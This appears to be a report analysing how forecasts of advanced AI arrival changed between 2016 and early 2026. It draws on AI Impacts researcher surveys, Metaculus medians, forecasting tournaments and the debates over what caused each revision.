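The answers in his tables do look like rounded guesses. The 2022 median was exactly five years ahead for 16 of the 32 tasks and exactly ten for another six. But some of the changes were sensible. Eight tasks went from ten years away in 2016 to five years away in 2022, so their predicted dates moved only from 2026 to 2027. Respondents had also noticed that AI was improving, at least on tasks they once thought were decades away. They brought publishable mathematical theorems closer by 29 years, winning the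 Putnam mathematics competition by 24 and writing a best-selling novel by 14.

Deciding when AI has done a task is partly subjective. Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 forecasts and judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones by February 2023, with a plausible range of 7 to 15. Unlike Alexander, he did not count writing a good high-school essay. By his estimate, the 2016 respondents had expected about nine milestones by then. Their forecasts became less accurate when he made all the predicted waits 1.5 times longer or shorter. The 2016 group seems to have had the overall pace about right, and the 2022 group, with six more years of evidence, moved most of the dates in the wrong direction.

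A survey's delay therefore includes both the revision lag and the time news takes to reach respondents, which was at least three years for the poker result. More frequent surveys would not make news reach them sooner.

### Metaculus from 2020

The question on weakly general AI is the easier of the two main Metaculus questions. Its median date swung back and forth even before it dropped in April 2022.

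| Date of reading | Median date for weakly general AI |
|---|---|
| When the question opened | 2055 |
| August 2020, after GPT-3 | 2032 |
| November 2020 | 2032 |
| October 2021 | 2047 |
| Early April 2022 | About 2042 |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 |

The opening date comes from Alexander. The next five come from Leong's (2022) forum post, *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, and the comments under it. Leong called the milestone AGI, but the figures match Alexander's account of the weakly general question.

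The strangest change is the median's 15-year rise between August 2020 and October 2021. Fourteen months without the milestone would normally move the median later by about a year, or somewhat less. Greg Colbourn, a commenter, wondered whether forecasters had lowered their expectations because OpenAI had not announced GPT-4. Alexander thought users had overreacted to GPT-3, then reversed most of the change for "approximately no reason".

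The pattern looks like an overreaction, but the size of the swings doesn't prove it. The forecast moved from 2055 to 2032, then to 2047 and then to 2028, and the squared changes add up to about 1,100. A rational forecaster could expect to move that much if her initial uncertainty had a standard deviation of about 33 years. Someone who gives the milestone the same small chance every year, with a median 35 years ahead, has a standard deviation of about 50 years. This reasoning applies to average dates and only roughly to medians, but it suggests that a very unsure forecaster could have made changes of this size for good reasons.

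There are fewer recorded forecasts for the harder question, on general AI. A team in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament recorded a median of 2042 during 2022 and noted that it had dropped by 15 years in recent months. By 31 October the median was 2040. Alexander found that the two questions had moved more or less together since both opened, which suggests that forecasters were responding to AI progress as a whole rather than to a particular item in the criteria.

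### The dispute over April 2022

Three results came out within about ten days in late March and early April 2022. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that training smaller models on more text produced better language models with the same computing power. Google introduced PaLM, which was much larger than GPT-3 and did better on many tests. OpenAI presented DALL-E 2, which made detailed images from written descriptions. On 12 April, Leong reported that the Metaculus median had fallen by six years and attributed the change to recent papers.

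Some Metaculus users defended the drop as a response to new information. One argued that Google could now turn money into better AI almost automatically, without a theoretical breakthrough. Another said that earlier papers had predicted that performance would keep improving with scale, and that the new results removed some of the remaining doubt. TemetNosce, a user ranked in the site's top 100, thought the sudden change was indefensible because the community's dates had already been far too late before the papers came out.

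A predictable result should change a forecast more when it removes more doubt. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 60% chance of reaching the milestone by 2040 if scaling keeps working and a 20% chance if it does not. If she was 80% sure it would, her overall forecast was 52%, and confirmation raises it by eight points. If she was only 50% sure, her forecast was 40%, and confirmation raises it by 20 points. So a large drop in the median date could be justified for people who had seriously doubted scaling, but not for people who already expected the results.

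The other explanation was that the papers had attracted new forecasters. A commenter on Leong's post, AllAmericanBreakfast, noted that about 60 people had joined the question within a few days, an increase of roughly 20%. He suspected that hype, and alarm on the forum LessWrong, had drawn them in, but he could not tell whether their forecasts were thoughtful or followed the crowd. Another commenter, Basil Halperin, counted 354 forecasters, up from 284 a month earlier, and asked whether the drop came only from the change in who was forecasting.

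Sixty newcomers could have caused the whole drop. Under the weighting rule that Metaculus publishes now, which may differ in detail from the 2022 version, the newest 60 of 354 forecasts hold about 83% of the total weight, enough to set the median if nobody else had updated. If 60 existing users had also updated during those days, the 120 recent forecasts would have held about 98% of the weight, leaving about 2% for the 234 people who did not update.

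This shows that a composition effect was possible, but not that it happened. The test would be to compare the forecasts that the same people made before and after the papers, but neither side in the dispute produced that comparison.

By the end of October the median had moved another eight years earlier, to 2028. This suggests the newcomers weren't simply carried away by excitement. If they had been, later visitors should have pulled the median back towards 2042 as the April forecasts lost weight. The further move is consistent with underreaction, but there was also more good news in those months, such as DeepMind's May paper on Gato, a single model that could play Atari games, caption images and control a robot arm. One series of forecasts on one question can't show whether forecasters were slow to learn or were responding to a run of good news.

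The most convincing account combines the two explanations. Daniel Kokotajlo, then an OpenAI employee, wrote that he returned to the question in April and May 2022 after two years without forecasting on it. He said that big events lead people to revisit their forecasts and think harder about arguments they could have considered earlier. Attention would then explain why the median moved in April, although the evidence behind the move had been building up since GPT-3. The size of a jump would also be a poor measure of how informative that week's news was.

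The researchers in the AI Impacts survey answered between June and August 2022, two to four months after these papers. Their median date for HLMI was one or two years earlier than in 2016. Metaculus users were forecasting a different milestone, but their median date changed by more than that within a few days.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute opened its tournament in June 2022, the same month as the AI Impacts survey. Its 169 participants forecast in four stages, first alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally with access to another team's arguments. The institute wanted participants to persuade one another as well as forecast accurately, so it asked for written reasons and rewarded explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

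Rose Hadshar and the institute published the AI results in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* One question was about the first AI system to pass four tests: a two-hour conversation under hostile questioning, strong answers across academic subjects, interview-level programming problems, and learning the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from at most 100 hours of play. Another was about the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his book on superintelligence, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists.

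| Forecast | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median date for a system that passes the four tests | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 90% range for that date | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 75% | 85% | 87% |

These medians come from small groups, because participants did not answer every question. Only nine AI experts gave a date for the four tests, and five answered the question about Bostrom. At most 34 superforecasters answered either question.

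On 31 October 2022, the Metaculus median for general AI was 2040. The tournament's superforecasters gave 2060 and its experts 2046, although their question was probably easier because it had an Atari game in place of the robotic assembly task.

Participants were following the other forecasts. One team's summary cited the Metaculus medians as a reason for expecting AI sooner, and noted how far they had moved that year. It also repeated AI Impacts' statement that the wait for HLMI had shortened by eight years since 2016, apparently without accounting for the six years that had passed. Agreement between the tournament and other sources is therefore weaker evidence than if the forecasters had worked independently.

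The same team explained why its members disagreed. Some extrapolated the rapid progress of the past year or two and expected advanced AI within a decade. Others pointed out that researchers had been making overoptimistic predictions about AI for about 75 years. Members of several teams also doubted that larger models would be enough without a new theoretical idea. The forecasters had seen largely the same news but disagreed about how much it should change a forecast.

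#### Whether the stages changed opinions

Discussion did not resolve these disagreements. After four months, the experts' median chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050 was more than double the superforecasters', and the two groups' median dates for the four tests were 14 years apart. The groups disagreed on most subjects in the tournament, and more on AI than on anything else.

The Forecasting Research Institute examined forecasts over the whole tournament in its 2023 report and found minimal convergence between the groups. The final gap alone would not have shown this, because the groups could have started even further apart. The four stages seem to have done little to bring them together, despite the rewards for persuasion.

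A superforecaster who learns that AI experts expect a milestone 14 years earlier than she does should normally move towards them unless she has a reason to discount their view. The same applies to the experts. The lack of movement is therefore reasonable only if both sides thought the other's opinion carried little information. Superforecasters might have suspected AI experts of overestimating their own field, for example, and experts might have thought that superforecasters did not understand the technology.

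#### The closing date

Participants stopped updating on 31 October 2022, when they knew of GPT-3, PaLM and the image generators but ChatGPT was still a month away.

The institute sent participants a follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023. This time they answered without discussion or rewards for accuracy. The survey repeated one tournament question, about the chance that world output in some year by 2100 will be at least 15% higher than in any earlier year. Among those who responded, the superforecasters' median rose from 2.75% to 3%, while the median fell from 16.9% to 10% for all experts and from 25% to 5% for AI experts.

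Only five of the AI experts had answered that question in the tournament, compared with 23 in the follow-up, so the 18 additional people could account for all of the experts' large drop even if the original five had not changed their answers. ChatGPT came out while the follow-up was open and may also have influenced the result, but the published medians do not separate answers given before its release from those given after it.

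## November 2022 to the end of 2023: ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4, a stronger language model, on 14 March 2023. Microsoft and Google announced chatbots between the two releases. Metaculus users could revise their forecasts on the day of each event, while AI Impacts did not survey researchers again until October 2023. Both the Metaculus users and the surveyed researchers came to expect advanced AI much sooner, but much of the change on Metaculus happened before ChatGPT's release.

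### Metaculus around the two releases

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives both Metaculus medians for 31 October 2022. Max Roser recorded the general AI median in November, in an article the World Economic Forum published as *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (2023). The research group Epoch AI included the same median in a review of AI forecasts in January 2023. Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023) reported both medians in round numbers on 24 March, ten days after GPT-4's release. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, an undated press report from after that release, compared the medians with those of about a year earlier.

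| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| About spring 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| November 2022 | No figure | 2040 |
| January 2023 | No figure | 2039 |
| 24 March 2023 | About mid-2025 | About 2033 |
| After GPT-4, undated | January 2026 | October 2031 |

ChatGPT seems to have had little immediate effect on the general AI forecast, which moved by about a year between November and January. The median fell by another six or seven years by the spring. There is no dated figure for early March, just before GPT-4, so these readings don't show how much of that fall was a response to GPT-4 and how much to earlier chatbots.

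The Decoder counted 747 forecasters on the weakly general question, up from 354 in mid-April 2022, so more than half had joined in about a year. Under the weighting rule that Metaculus now publishes, the newest 37 of 747 forecasts hold about half the weight. An average of about eight people joined each week, so five weeks of new forecasters could have set the median if no existing user had updated. As in April 2022, the published figures do not separate newcomers from people who changed their minds.

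Manifold offers no usable price history for these months. The creator of one market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, noted that the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was 18 October 2025 when trading opened. A surviving copy of the market shows a price of 29%, but it is undated, so the price cannot be matched to any release. The price is also hard to compare with the Metaculus median because the market's outcome depended on whether "industry experts" agreed that AI had met the milestone. One user refused to bet for that reason. Another bet 500 mana on NO because the Metaculus criteria required a single unified system that could play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

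### How much of the fall came before ChatGPT

The Decoder reported that Metaculus users had moved their forecast for general AI about 25 years earlier within a year, and suggested that recent advances in language models were probably the cause. Most of the change came before ChatGPT and GPT-4, though a reader in the spring of 2023 could easily have attributed it to them. The median had already dropped from mid-2057 to 2040 by November 2022, about two-thirds of the total fall. The forecast for weakly general AI moved 17 years earlier, and about 14 of those years came before ChatGPT.

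Measuring the fall in years overstates the importance of its early part, because a distant median moves many years on little evidence. The forecast wait for general AI fell by about half before ChatGPT and by about half again afterwards. If forecasters thought general AI had the same chance of arriving each year, those waits would correspond to the following probabilities.

| | About spring 2022 | November 2022 | After GPT-4 |
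|---|---|---|---|
| Median date for general AI | Mid-2057 | 2040 | October 2031 |
| Wait | 35 years | 18 years | 9 years |
| Implied chance in any one year | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| Implied chance by mid-2040 | 30% | 50% | 75% |

On this measure, the forecast rose 20 points before ChatGPT and 25 points after it. The percentages are approximate because the measure assumes a constant yearly chance, which Metaculus users did not. But they show that the forecast rose about as much in the months after ChatGPT as in the months before it, even though the later months account for only a third of the years by which the forecast date moved.

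### The March 2023 forum argument

Leong posted the new medians on the forum LessWrong and asked whether they might be a "fire alarm" for AGI. A commenter, Gabe M, plotted every recorded median for general AI against the date Metaculus showed it and fitted a straight line. By that line, the forecast date was getting 5.5 years earlier per calendar year, and the forecast date and the calendar date would meet on 9 October 2025.

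Another commenter, gwern, pointed out that a single line described the median poorly, because it had drifted later through 2021 and then dropped steeply. Gabe M's line does fit the end of the series badly, since its slope and end point put the median at about 2040 on the day of the post, when the real one was about 2033. Gabe M then fitted a new line to only the forecasts made since the start of 2022. The forecast date was moving 16 years earlier per year, and on the new line it would meet the current date on 31 October 2023, seven months away.

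Hardly anyone on Metaculus expected general AI by that Halloween. If the fall in their median forecast was as predictable as the line suggests, the forecasters were underreacting and should have lowered it at once.

Gabe M chose the line after seeing the data, which weakens the argument. Someone who had done the same at the end of 2021 would have predicted that the median would get later. A commenter, dsj, similarly objected that the choice of model can decide the conclusion in advance. To dsj, the series looked like one very steep revision in early 2022 followed by a roughly flat period, with a lot of noise. The January and March 2023 readings suggest a second large drop, which dsj's description leaves out, but two drops are not a steady trend either.

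The fall did not continue. Grace and colleagues give a Metaculus median of 2031 for January 2025, almost the same as The Decoder's figure from the spring of 2023. The median had not fallen to the current date, as the line implied it would, or gone back towards 2040, as it might have if excited newcomers had caused the drop and then left.

Some commenters criticized the revisions and said people should "update all the way", meaning that anyone who followed the field had known for years what was coming. One anonymous reader replied that most people had only just been able to try the systems, and before that had no reliable way to tell GPT-4 from heavily promoted products that had disappointed, such as IBM's Watson. On this view, ChatGPT was news to most forecasters even if a few specialists already knew what it could do, and a late revision could still be rational.

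Christopher King, another commenter, found a contradiction between Metaculus questions. Users expected superintelligence about three and a half years (42.6 months) after weakly general AI, yet Leong's medians put general AI, a lower bar than superintelligence, about eight years after weakly general AI. A second reader attributed this to differences in the criteria, but King thought the criteria still implied that the gap to superintelligence should be longer. Different people forecast on each question and return at different times, so the combined forecasts need not be consistent in the way one person's should be.

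### Forecasters who answered again

Samotsvety is a small team of forecasters with a strong record, mostly on questions about geopolitics and technology that settle within a year. In September 2022 it gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and 73% by 2100. Epoch AI asked for an update for its review, and the team met on 21 January 2023, seven weeks after ChatGPT's release. Its definition of AGI was a system that could pass a hostile conversation test against someone in the top 5% for knowledge, with access to experts. Samotsvety reported these averages for the eight forecasters who answered:

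| Forecast in January 2023 | Average | Range across forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2030 | 31% | 20–40% |
| AGI by 2050 | 63% | 44–75% |
| AGI by 2100 | 81% | 67–93% |
| Year with a 50% chance of AGI | 2041 | 2034–2060 |

The team described its earlier forecasts as "a bit lower" than the new ones. That is fair for the 2100 forecast, which rose by eight points, but it understates the change in the 20-year forecast. Interpolating between the new figures for 2030 and 2050 gives a chance of about 50% by late 2042, up from 32% about four months earlier.

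The composition effect was probably small, because almost the same people took part both times. They may still be unusual, since team members who find AI interesting are more likely to join. Two of the eight gave much later dates than the others, 2050 and 2060, and without them the average date would have been about 2037.

Samotsvety revised its forecast only partly because of news. The forecasters had used the latest systems and seen other people build new applications on them, and they knew that Microsoft was discussing a new investment of billions in OpenAI. They had also had more time to think. Some had relied on general rules for estimating the chance of events that have never happened, and the team as a whole had moved towards imagining AI progress year by year, including the risk of a slowdown or a war over Taiwan. As with the Metaculus users who came back to the question in April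 2022, part of the revision seems to have come from belatedly thinking through arguments that were already available.

More discussion does not always change people's views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a 2023 collaboration in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people. The worried participants, all specialists, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning one that ends humanity or does it lasting, severe damage. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The two sides worked together to find questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

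Neither side moved much towards the other. They expected that learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would narrow their 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. The collaboration concerned risk rather than dates, so it has no median to compare with those from Metaculus. But the two sides expected most of the gap to remain even after several more years of AI news, which suggests that they were not disagreeing about the latest models.

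### The October 2023 survey of researchers

AI Impacts sent its 2023 survey to test groups on 11 October and to everyone else on 15 October, and closed it on 24 October. By then ChatGPT had been available for more than ten months and GPT-4 for seven. Of the 2,778 respondents, 1,714 gave usable forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 for the full automation of labour.

| Forecast | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Change |
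|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2029 | 2027 | 2 years earlier |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2060 | 2047 | 13 years earlier |
| 10% chance of full automation of labour | 2050 | 2037 | 13 years earlier |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2164 | 2116 | 48 years earlier |

The HLMI median had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. It now moved 13 years in the fourteen months between surveys.

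The 13-year change for HLMI and the 48-year change for full automation are proportionally about the same size. The wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24 and the wait for full automation from 142 years to 93, a cut of about 35% in each case. A straight line between the 2022 survey's 10% and 50% dates gives about a 33% chance of HLMI by 2047 and the same chance of full automation by 2116. The 2023 respondents gave 50% for both, an increase of about 17 points. The real 2022 curves probably rose faster in the early years than a straight line does, so the true increase would be somewhat smaller.

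Grace and colleagues cannot explain why two similar milestones are about 70 years apart. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought that 2047 was late but reasonable, and that readers should ignore 2116 except to compare it with answers to the same question in other years. This report uses it for that comparison. The two questions went to different groups of respondents, and the answers to both changed by the same proportion.

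The wording of the HLMI question still mattered a lot. Respondents who gave a year for each probability put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each year put it 34 years away. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year change between surveys. Even 34 years is shorter than the 37 years that the 2022 survey found for both versions combined, so the direction of the change does not depend on the wording.

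Researchers brought their dates forward, but their other answers suggest that they were not simply caught up in the mood of 2023, when two widely signed letters warned about AI. Their average probability that HLMI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, fell from 14% in 2022 to 9%, and their average probability for extremely good and extremely bad outcomes together also fell slightly. 60% thought that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their careers than in the first, close to the 56% in 2022 and below the 67% in 2016.

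### Which tasks moved most

AI Impacts asked about the same 32 narrower tasks in both surveys. The median date moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average change was one year earlier. Grace and colleagues tested the changes among respondents who gave a year for each probability. The table shows the largest changes and some of the smallest, along with the four occupations in the survey. Each figure is the number of years by which the wait shortened, so a negative number means it became longer.

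| Milestone | Years cut from the wait | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Automate the work of an AI researcher | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 |
| Write a best-selling novel or story | 6.1 | 2.4 to 9.7 |
| Automate the work of a surgeon | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 |
| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 5.0 | 1.1 to 8.9 |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 3.5 | 0.3 to 6.8 |
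| Automate the work of a shop assistant | 3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 |
| Win the Putnam mathematics competition | 2.9 | −4.9 to 10.8 |
| Prove theorems that top journals would publish | −0.1 | −7.4 to 7.2 |
| Automate the work of a truck driver | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | −3.5 | −7.2 to 0.1 |

Chatbots write and answer questions, so one would expect forecasts for those tasks to be among the ones that moved most after ChatGPT. The forecast for writing a best-selling novel also moved the most of any task when AI Impacts combined both versions of the question. The pattern is loose, however, since the forecast for a running robot moved as much as the one for a shop assistant, and the expected wait for publishable theorems did not change.

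Fourteen months had passed, so a respondent who kept the same date in mind would have shortened her wait by that much. Few of the changes are clearly larger than that. The interval lies wholly above fourteen months for only one of the 32 tasks, the best-selling novel, and one of the four occupations, AI researcher.

Researchers therefore had firm new views about machines that could do everything but only vague ones about most particular tasks. One explanation is that they shortened all their expected waits by roughly the same proportion. Allowing for the time between surveys, if everyone had cut their waits by a third, a task five years away in 2022 would have moved about half a year earlier, and one ten years away about two years earlier. The actual average shift was one year, which falls between these. Reasoning task by task would probably have produced a less even pattern, so the responses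 look more like a general impression that AI was moving faster.

AI Impacts also added seven new tasks in 2023, which have no earlier forecasts. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues report median forecasts of 19 years for researching and writing a high-quality machine learning paper, 17 years for wiring a new house and 27 years for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem.

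### Whether different people had answered

AI Impacts went from surveying two publication venues to six in 2023, so the earlier dates might have come from a different kind of researcher. Grace and colleagues checked this by comparing the 58% of participants who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the original venues, with the other 42%. The two groups' median dates differed by about three months for HLMI and about six years for full automation. The added researchers could therefore account for only about three of the 48 years by which the combined date for full automation moved earlier.

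Where respondents had studied made more difference. People who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than everyone else, and they made up about 39% of those who answered the HLMI question in 2023 and gave a region. If their share was larger than in 2022, that would have brought the date forward. But the 11-year gap is smaller than the 13-year change, so a larger share could not explain all of it. A rise of ten percentage points would account for about one year.

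Newcomers excited by ChatGPT were also largely absent from the AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts invited people who had published at the six venues in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of that year, so anyone it drew into AI research would have been too late to qualify. On Metaculus, by contrast, anybody could open an account the day after a release and enter a forecast.

Grace and colleagues could not fully rule out some differences between the 2022 and 2023 respondents. In 2022, 73% of respondents finished the survey, compared with 95% in 2023, so the later group may include more people with little patience for the subject. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among people who did not reply, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited. These gaps would affect the change between surveys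 only if they had been different in 2022. Seniority had no significant effect on the HLMI date. The best test would compare the answers of matched respondents from 2022 and 2023, but the published results do not include this comparison.

### Fitting and combining the answers

AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a standard curve with two adjustable numbers, to the three points each respondent gives. The curve can match any two of the points but usually not all three.

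Adamczewski found that more than 15% of the gamma curves fitted to respondents' answers were extremely poor fits. In one example, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. He replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that passed through every point, but the combined forecast hardly moved. He suggests this may be because most of the original fits were acceptable, though he does not fully understand why the effect was so small. Poor fitting is therefore unlikely to have caused the 13-year change.

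How AI Impacts combines the curves matters more, because a few very confident people can shift an average a lot. Adamczewski's alternative, the median of the pooled answers on tasks and occupations, gave a 50% date of 2073. He had only moderate confidence that pooling was an improvement, and very low confidence that using the median was.

Adamczewski reanalysed only the 2023 answers, so he does not show how large the change from 2022 would be under his method. It might well be larger in years. If the pooled wait had also fallen by about 35%, to 50 years in 2023, it would have been about 77 years in 2022. The median date would then have moved from about 2099 to 2073, which is 26 years rather than the headline 13, although the proportional revision would be the same.

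The raw answers avoid both problems because they need no curves or averaging. AI Impacts asked for the year with a 50% chance of HLMI, and the median answer was 40 years away in 2016 and 20 years away in 2023. It also asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years, and the median answer rose from 30% to 50%. The first result moves the date from 2056 to 2043, a 13-year change that is close to the 14-year change in the combined forecasts over the same period. Since the combined date had moved only one year by 2022, most of this change probably came afterwards.

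Researchers' forecasts still differed from each other by far more than they had shifted. In Adamczewski's pooled results, the middle half of respondents gave anything from a 1% to a 60% chance that AI could automate all tasks or occupations by 2048. One large group thought full automation of labour by 2100 was almost certain, and another thought it was almost impossible. With opinion split this way, the combined date depends heavily on how many people are in each group, and a few people changing sides can move it by decades.

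Adamczewski looked at 20 academic articles that cited the 2023 results. Seven quoted a date for HLMI or full automation, and six of those gave only the HLMI date, which was the earlier of the two.

If researchers had overreacted to ChatGPT and GPT-4, their forecast dates should have moved later again in the next survey. One reader of Mowshowitz's post expected people to lose faith in language models during 2024, and thought all the forecast dates would then be much further away.

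## 2024 and 2025: reasoning models, shorter forecasts and then longer ones

Researchers remained confident in language models during 2024. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September and announced its successor, o3, on 20 December. Many people who follow AI came to expect AGI sooner. In April 2025, *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies fully automate their own research within two years, reached a very large audience. The mood changed in the second half of 2025, around the time OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, and forecasts lengthened. The few dated forecasts from these two years changed less than the mood did.

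### The December 2024 survey of researchers

AI Impacts surveyed researchers for the fourth time in December 2024, according to the writer Benjamin Todd in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The report's title, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, suggests that forecast dates moved earlier again, but not by how many years. Neither the title nor Todd's discussion of the survey, which concerns a mathematics question, gives an HLMI date to compare with the 2047 date from the 2023 survey.

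In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues reported a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. This implies a chance of roughly 3% in the fourteen months before the next survey and an average of 2% for each year between 2027 and 2047. Researchers who learned only that HLMI had not arrived would have moved their median about a year later, to 2048. To keep it at 2047, they would have needed some evidence of faster progress than they had expected.

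Respondents in December 2024 could have known about o1, which had been out for about three months, but not about o3 if they answered before 20 December. AI Impacts has listed no later survey that could show o3's effect on forecasts.

In 2023, AI Impacts was already using the six publication venues that Grace lists (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and JMLR), so the move from two venues to six can't explain a change between 2023 and 2024.

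The results may still partly reflect a change in who responded, because the number of respondents fell from 2,778 to 1,580. In 2023, AI Impacts invited people who had published the year before. If it did the same in 2024, that survey was the first that could include many people whom ChatGPT had drawn into AI research, and they may have expected faster progress than other respondents.

The survey's invitations could also make its results too steady. Grace notes that they link to earlier surveys, and a researcher who looks up the previous median and adjusts from there will probably move too little after important news.

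In July 2025 AlexChalk, in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), asked an online forum for newer surveys of researchers, and Grace replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon". AI Impacts published them in September 2026, after the reversal of 2025 was over. Until then, its most recent public date was 2047, from a survey that closed eleven months before o1's release.

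### The Metaculus median for general AI

Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, reported in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026) that the Metaculus median had moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 by the time he recorded it on 29 January 2026. Other sources roughly agree. Grace and colleagues give 2031 for January 2025, and Longterm Wiki's copy of the question page, saved on 26 February 2026, shows April 2033, with about 1,800 forecasters.

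The table adds the median that The Decoder reported after GPT-4's release. The last column assumes that general AI has the same chance of arriving in every year, as in the comparison of the 2022 and 2023 medians.

| Date of reading | Median date for general AI | Wait | Implied chance in any one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| About spring 2023 | October 2031 | 8.5 years | 7.8% |
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | 6.5 years | 10.1% |
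| Late January 2026 | November 2033 | 7.8 years | 8.5% |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | 7.1 years | 9.3% |

The median moved only three months earlier between spring 2023 and the start of 2025. But nearly two years had passed without general AI, which would normally push the date later, so forecasters had grown more optimistic than the small shift suggests. Without a reading from summer 2024, it's impossible to tell how much of that optimism came from o1 and o3 and how much came before them.

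Wiblin says that by late 2025 people's forecasts were longer than they had been before the reasoning models. On Metaculus this is true of the median date, which was two years later than in the spring of 2023, but the wait until that date was slightly shorter. Which comparison is fairer depends on how forecasters had spread their probability. If they saw the same chance every year, they ended 2025 slightly more optimistic than they had been after GPT-4. If they had concentrated their probability around 2031, the median should hardly have moved as time passed, so a median of November 2033 means they had become more pessimistic.

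There are no readings between the start of 2025 and January 2026, so these figures would not show it if the median had dropped well below July 2031 after *AI 2027* in April and risen after GPT-5 in August.

Manifold prices could have helped, because users had created a market for each of the coming years on whether AGI would arrive by then. But Wiblin uses Metaculus for his crowd forecast, so his account has no dated Manifold price to compare with either reading.

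### How much of the delay was time passing

Over about 13 months, the median moved 28 months later, which Wiblin rounds to two and a half years. Some of that shift would have happened even if nobody had changed their mind, because a median date moves later when a year passes without the event. The size of this effect depends on how much probability forecasters had put on the event happening in 2025.

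| Forecast at the start of 2025 | Delay from time passing | Remaining delay | Chance by July 2031 if only time had passed | Chance by July 2031 after the actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 10% chance in every year | 13 months | 15 months | 44% | 38% |
| 3% for 2025 and about 8% for each year near 2031 | 2 months | 26 months | 48% | 31% |

The second row is probably closer to the truth, because few forecasters are likely to have given AI a 10% chance of meeting all the Metaculus criteria, including the robotic one, in 2025. The passage of time therefore probably explains only a few of the 28 months. Even in the first row, it explains less than half of them.

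The chance of general AI by July 2031 started at 50% and fell 6 to 17 percentage points more than the passage of time would explain. This moderate loss of confidence is smaller than "two and a half years" might suggest.

The shift in median dates may also exaggerate how much forecasters' views changed. Wiblin argues that AI companies have grown quickly by taking chips, electricity and skilled staff from other uses, and that by about 2032 there will be little left to take. A forecaster who accepts this should give each year after 2032 less probability than each year before it. If she gives the later years half as much, the same loss of confidence will move her median twice as far once it has passed 2032. The Metaculus median passed 2032 during 2025.

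Because recent forecasts count so much more than older ones, a few dozen people who returned to the question or joined it in late 2025 could have caused the whole delay, even if most of the 1,800 forecasters did not update. A similarly small group could have caused the seven-month move in the other direction by 26 February 2026.

### Why people expected AGI later

The heads of three leading companies gave short timelines in early 2025, and Wiblin quotes their statements as evidence of a "great timelines contraction". Sam Altman said OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought it was probably three to five years away, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected the equivalent of a country of geniuses in a data centre in two to three years. These statements are weak evidence about forecasts, because company heads have a commercial reason to sound confident and were not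 answering a fixed question.

Wiblin thinks the excitement slightly overstated what people believed. *AI 2027* depicts a superhuman AI programmer arriving about a year and a half earlier than its team expected.

#### Skills that did not spread

AI companies trained the reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for attempts that succeed. It works most easily in subjects such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. Many people hoped the models would also improve at work that is hard to check, just as training models to follow instructions had improved their answers on almost every subject.

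During 2025 the models became much better at mathematics and coding, but they did not suddenly learn to book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this had lengthened his forecast. He had seen the spread of skills from mathematics and coding to tasks like these as one plausible route to very rapid progress, and he now considered it more or less ruled out.

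#### The cost of longer thinking and more training

Reasoning models did better than earlier models partly because they reasoned more skilfully and partly because they spent longer on each question. At first, outsiders could not easily tell how much each factor contributed. Wiblin, who relies mainly on public analyses by the philosopher Toby Ord, says that more than two-thirds of the improvement appears to have come from longer thinking.

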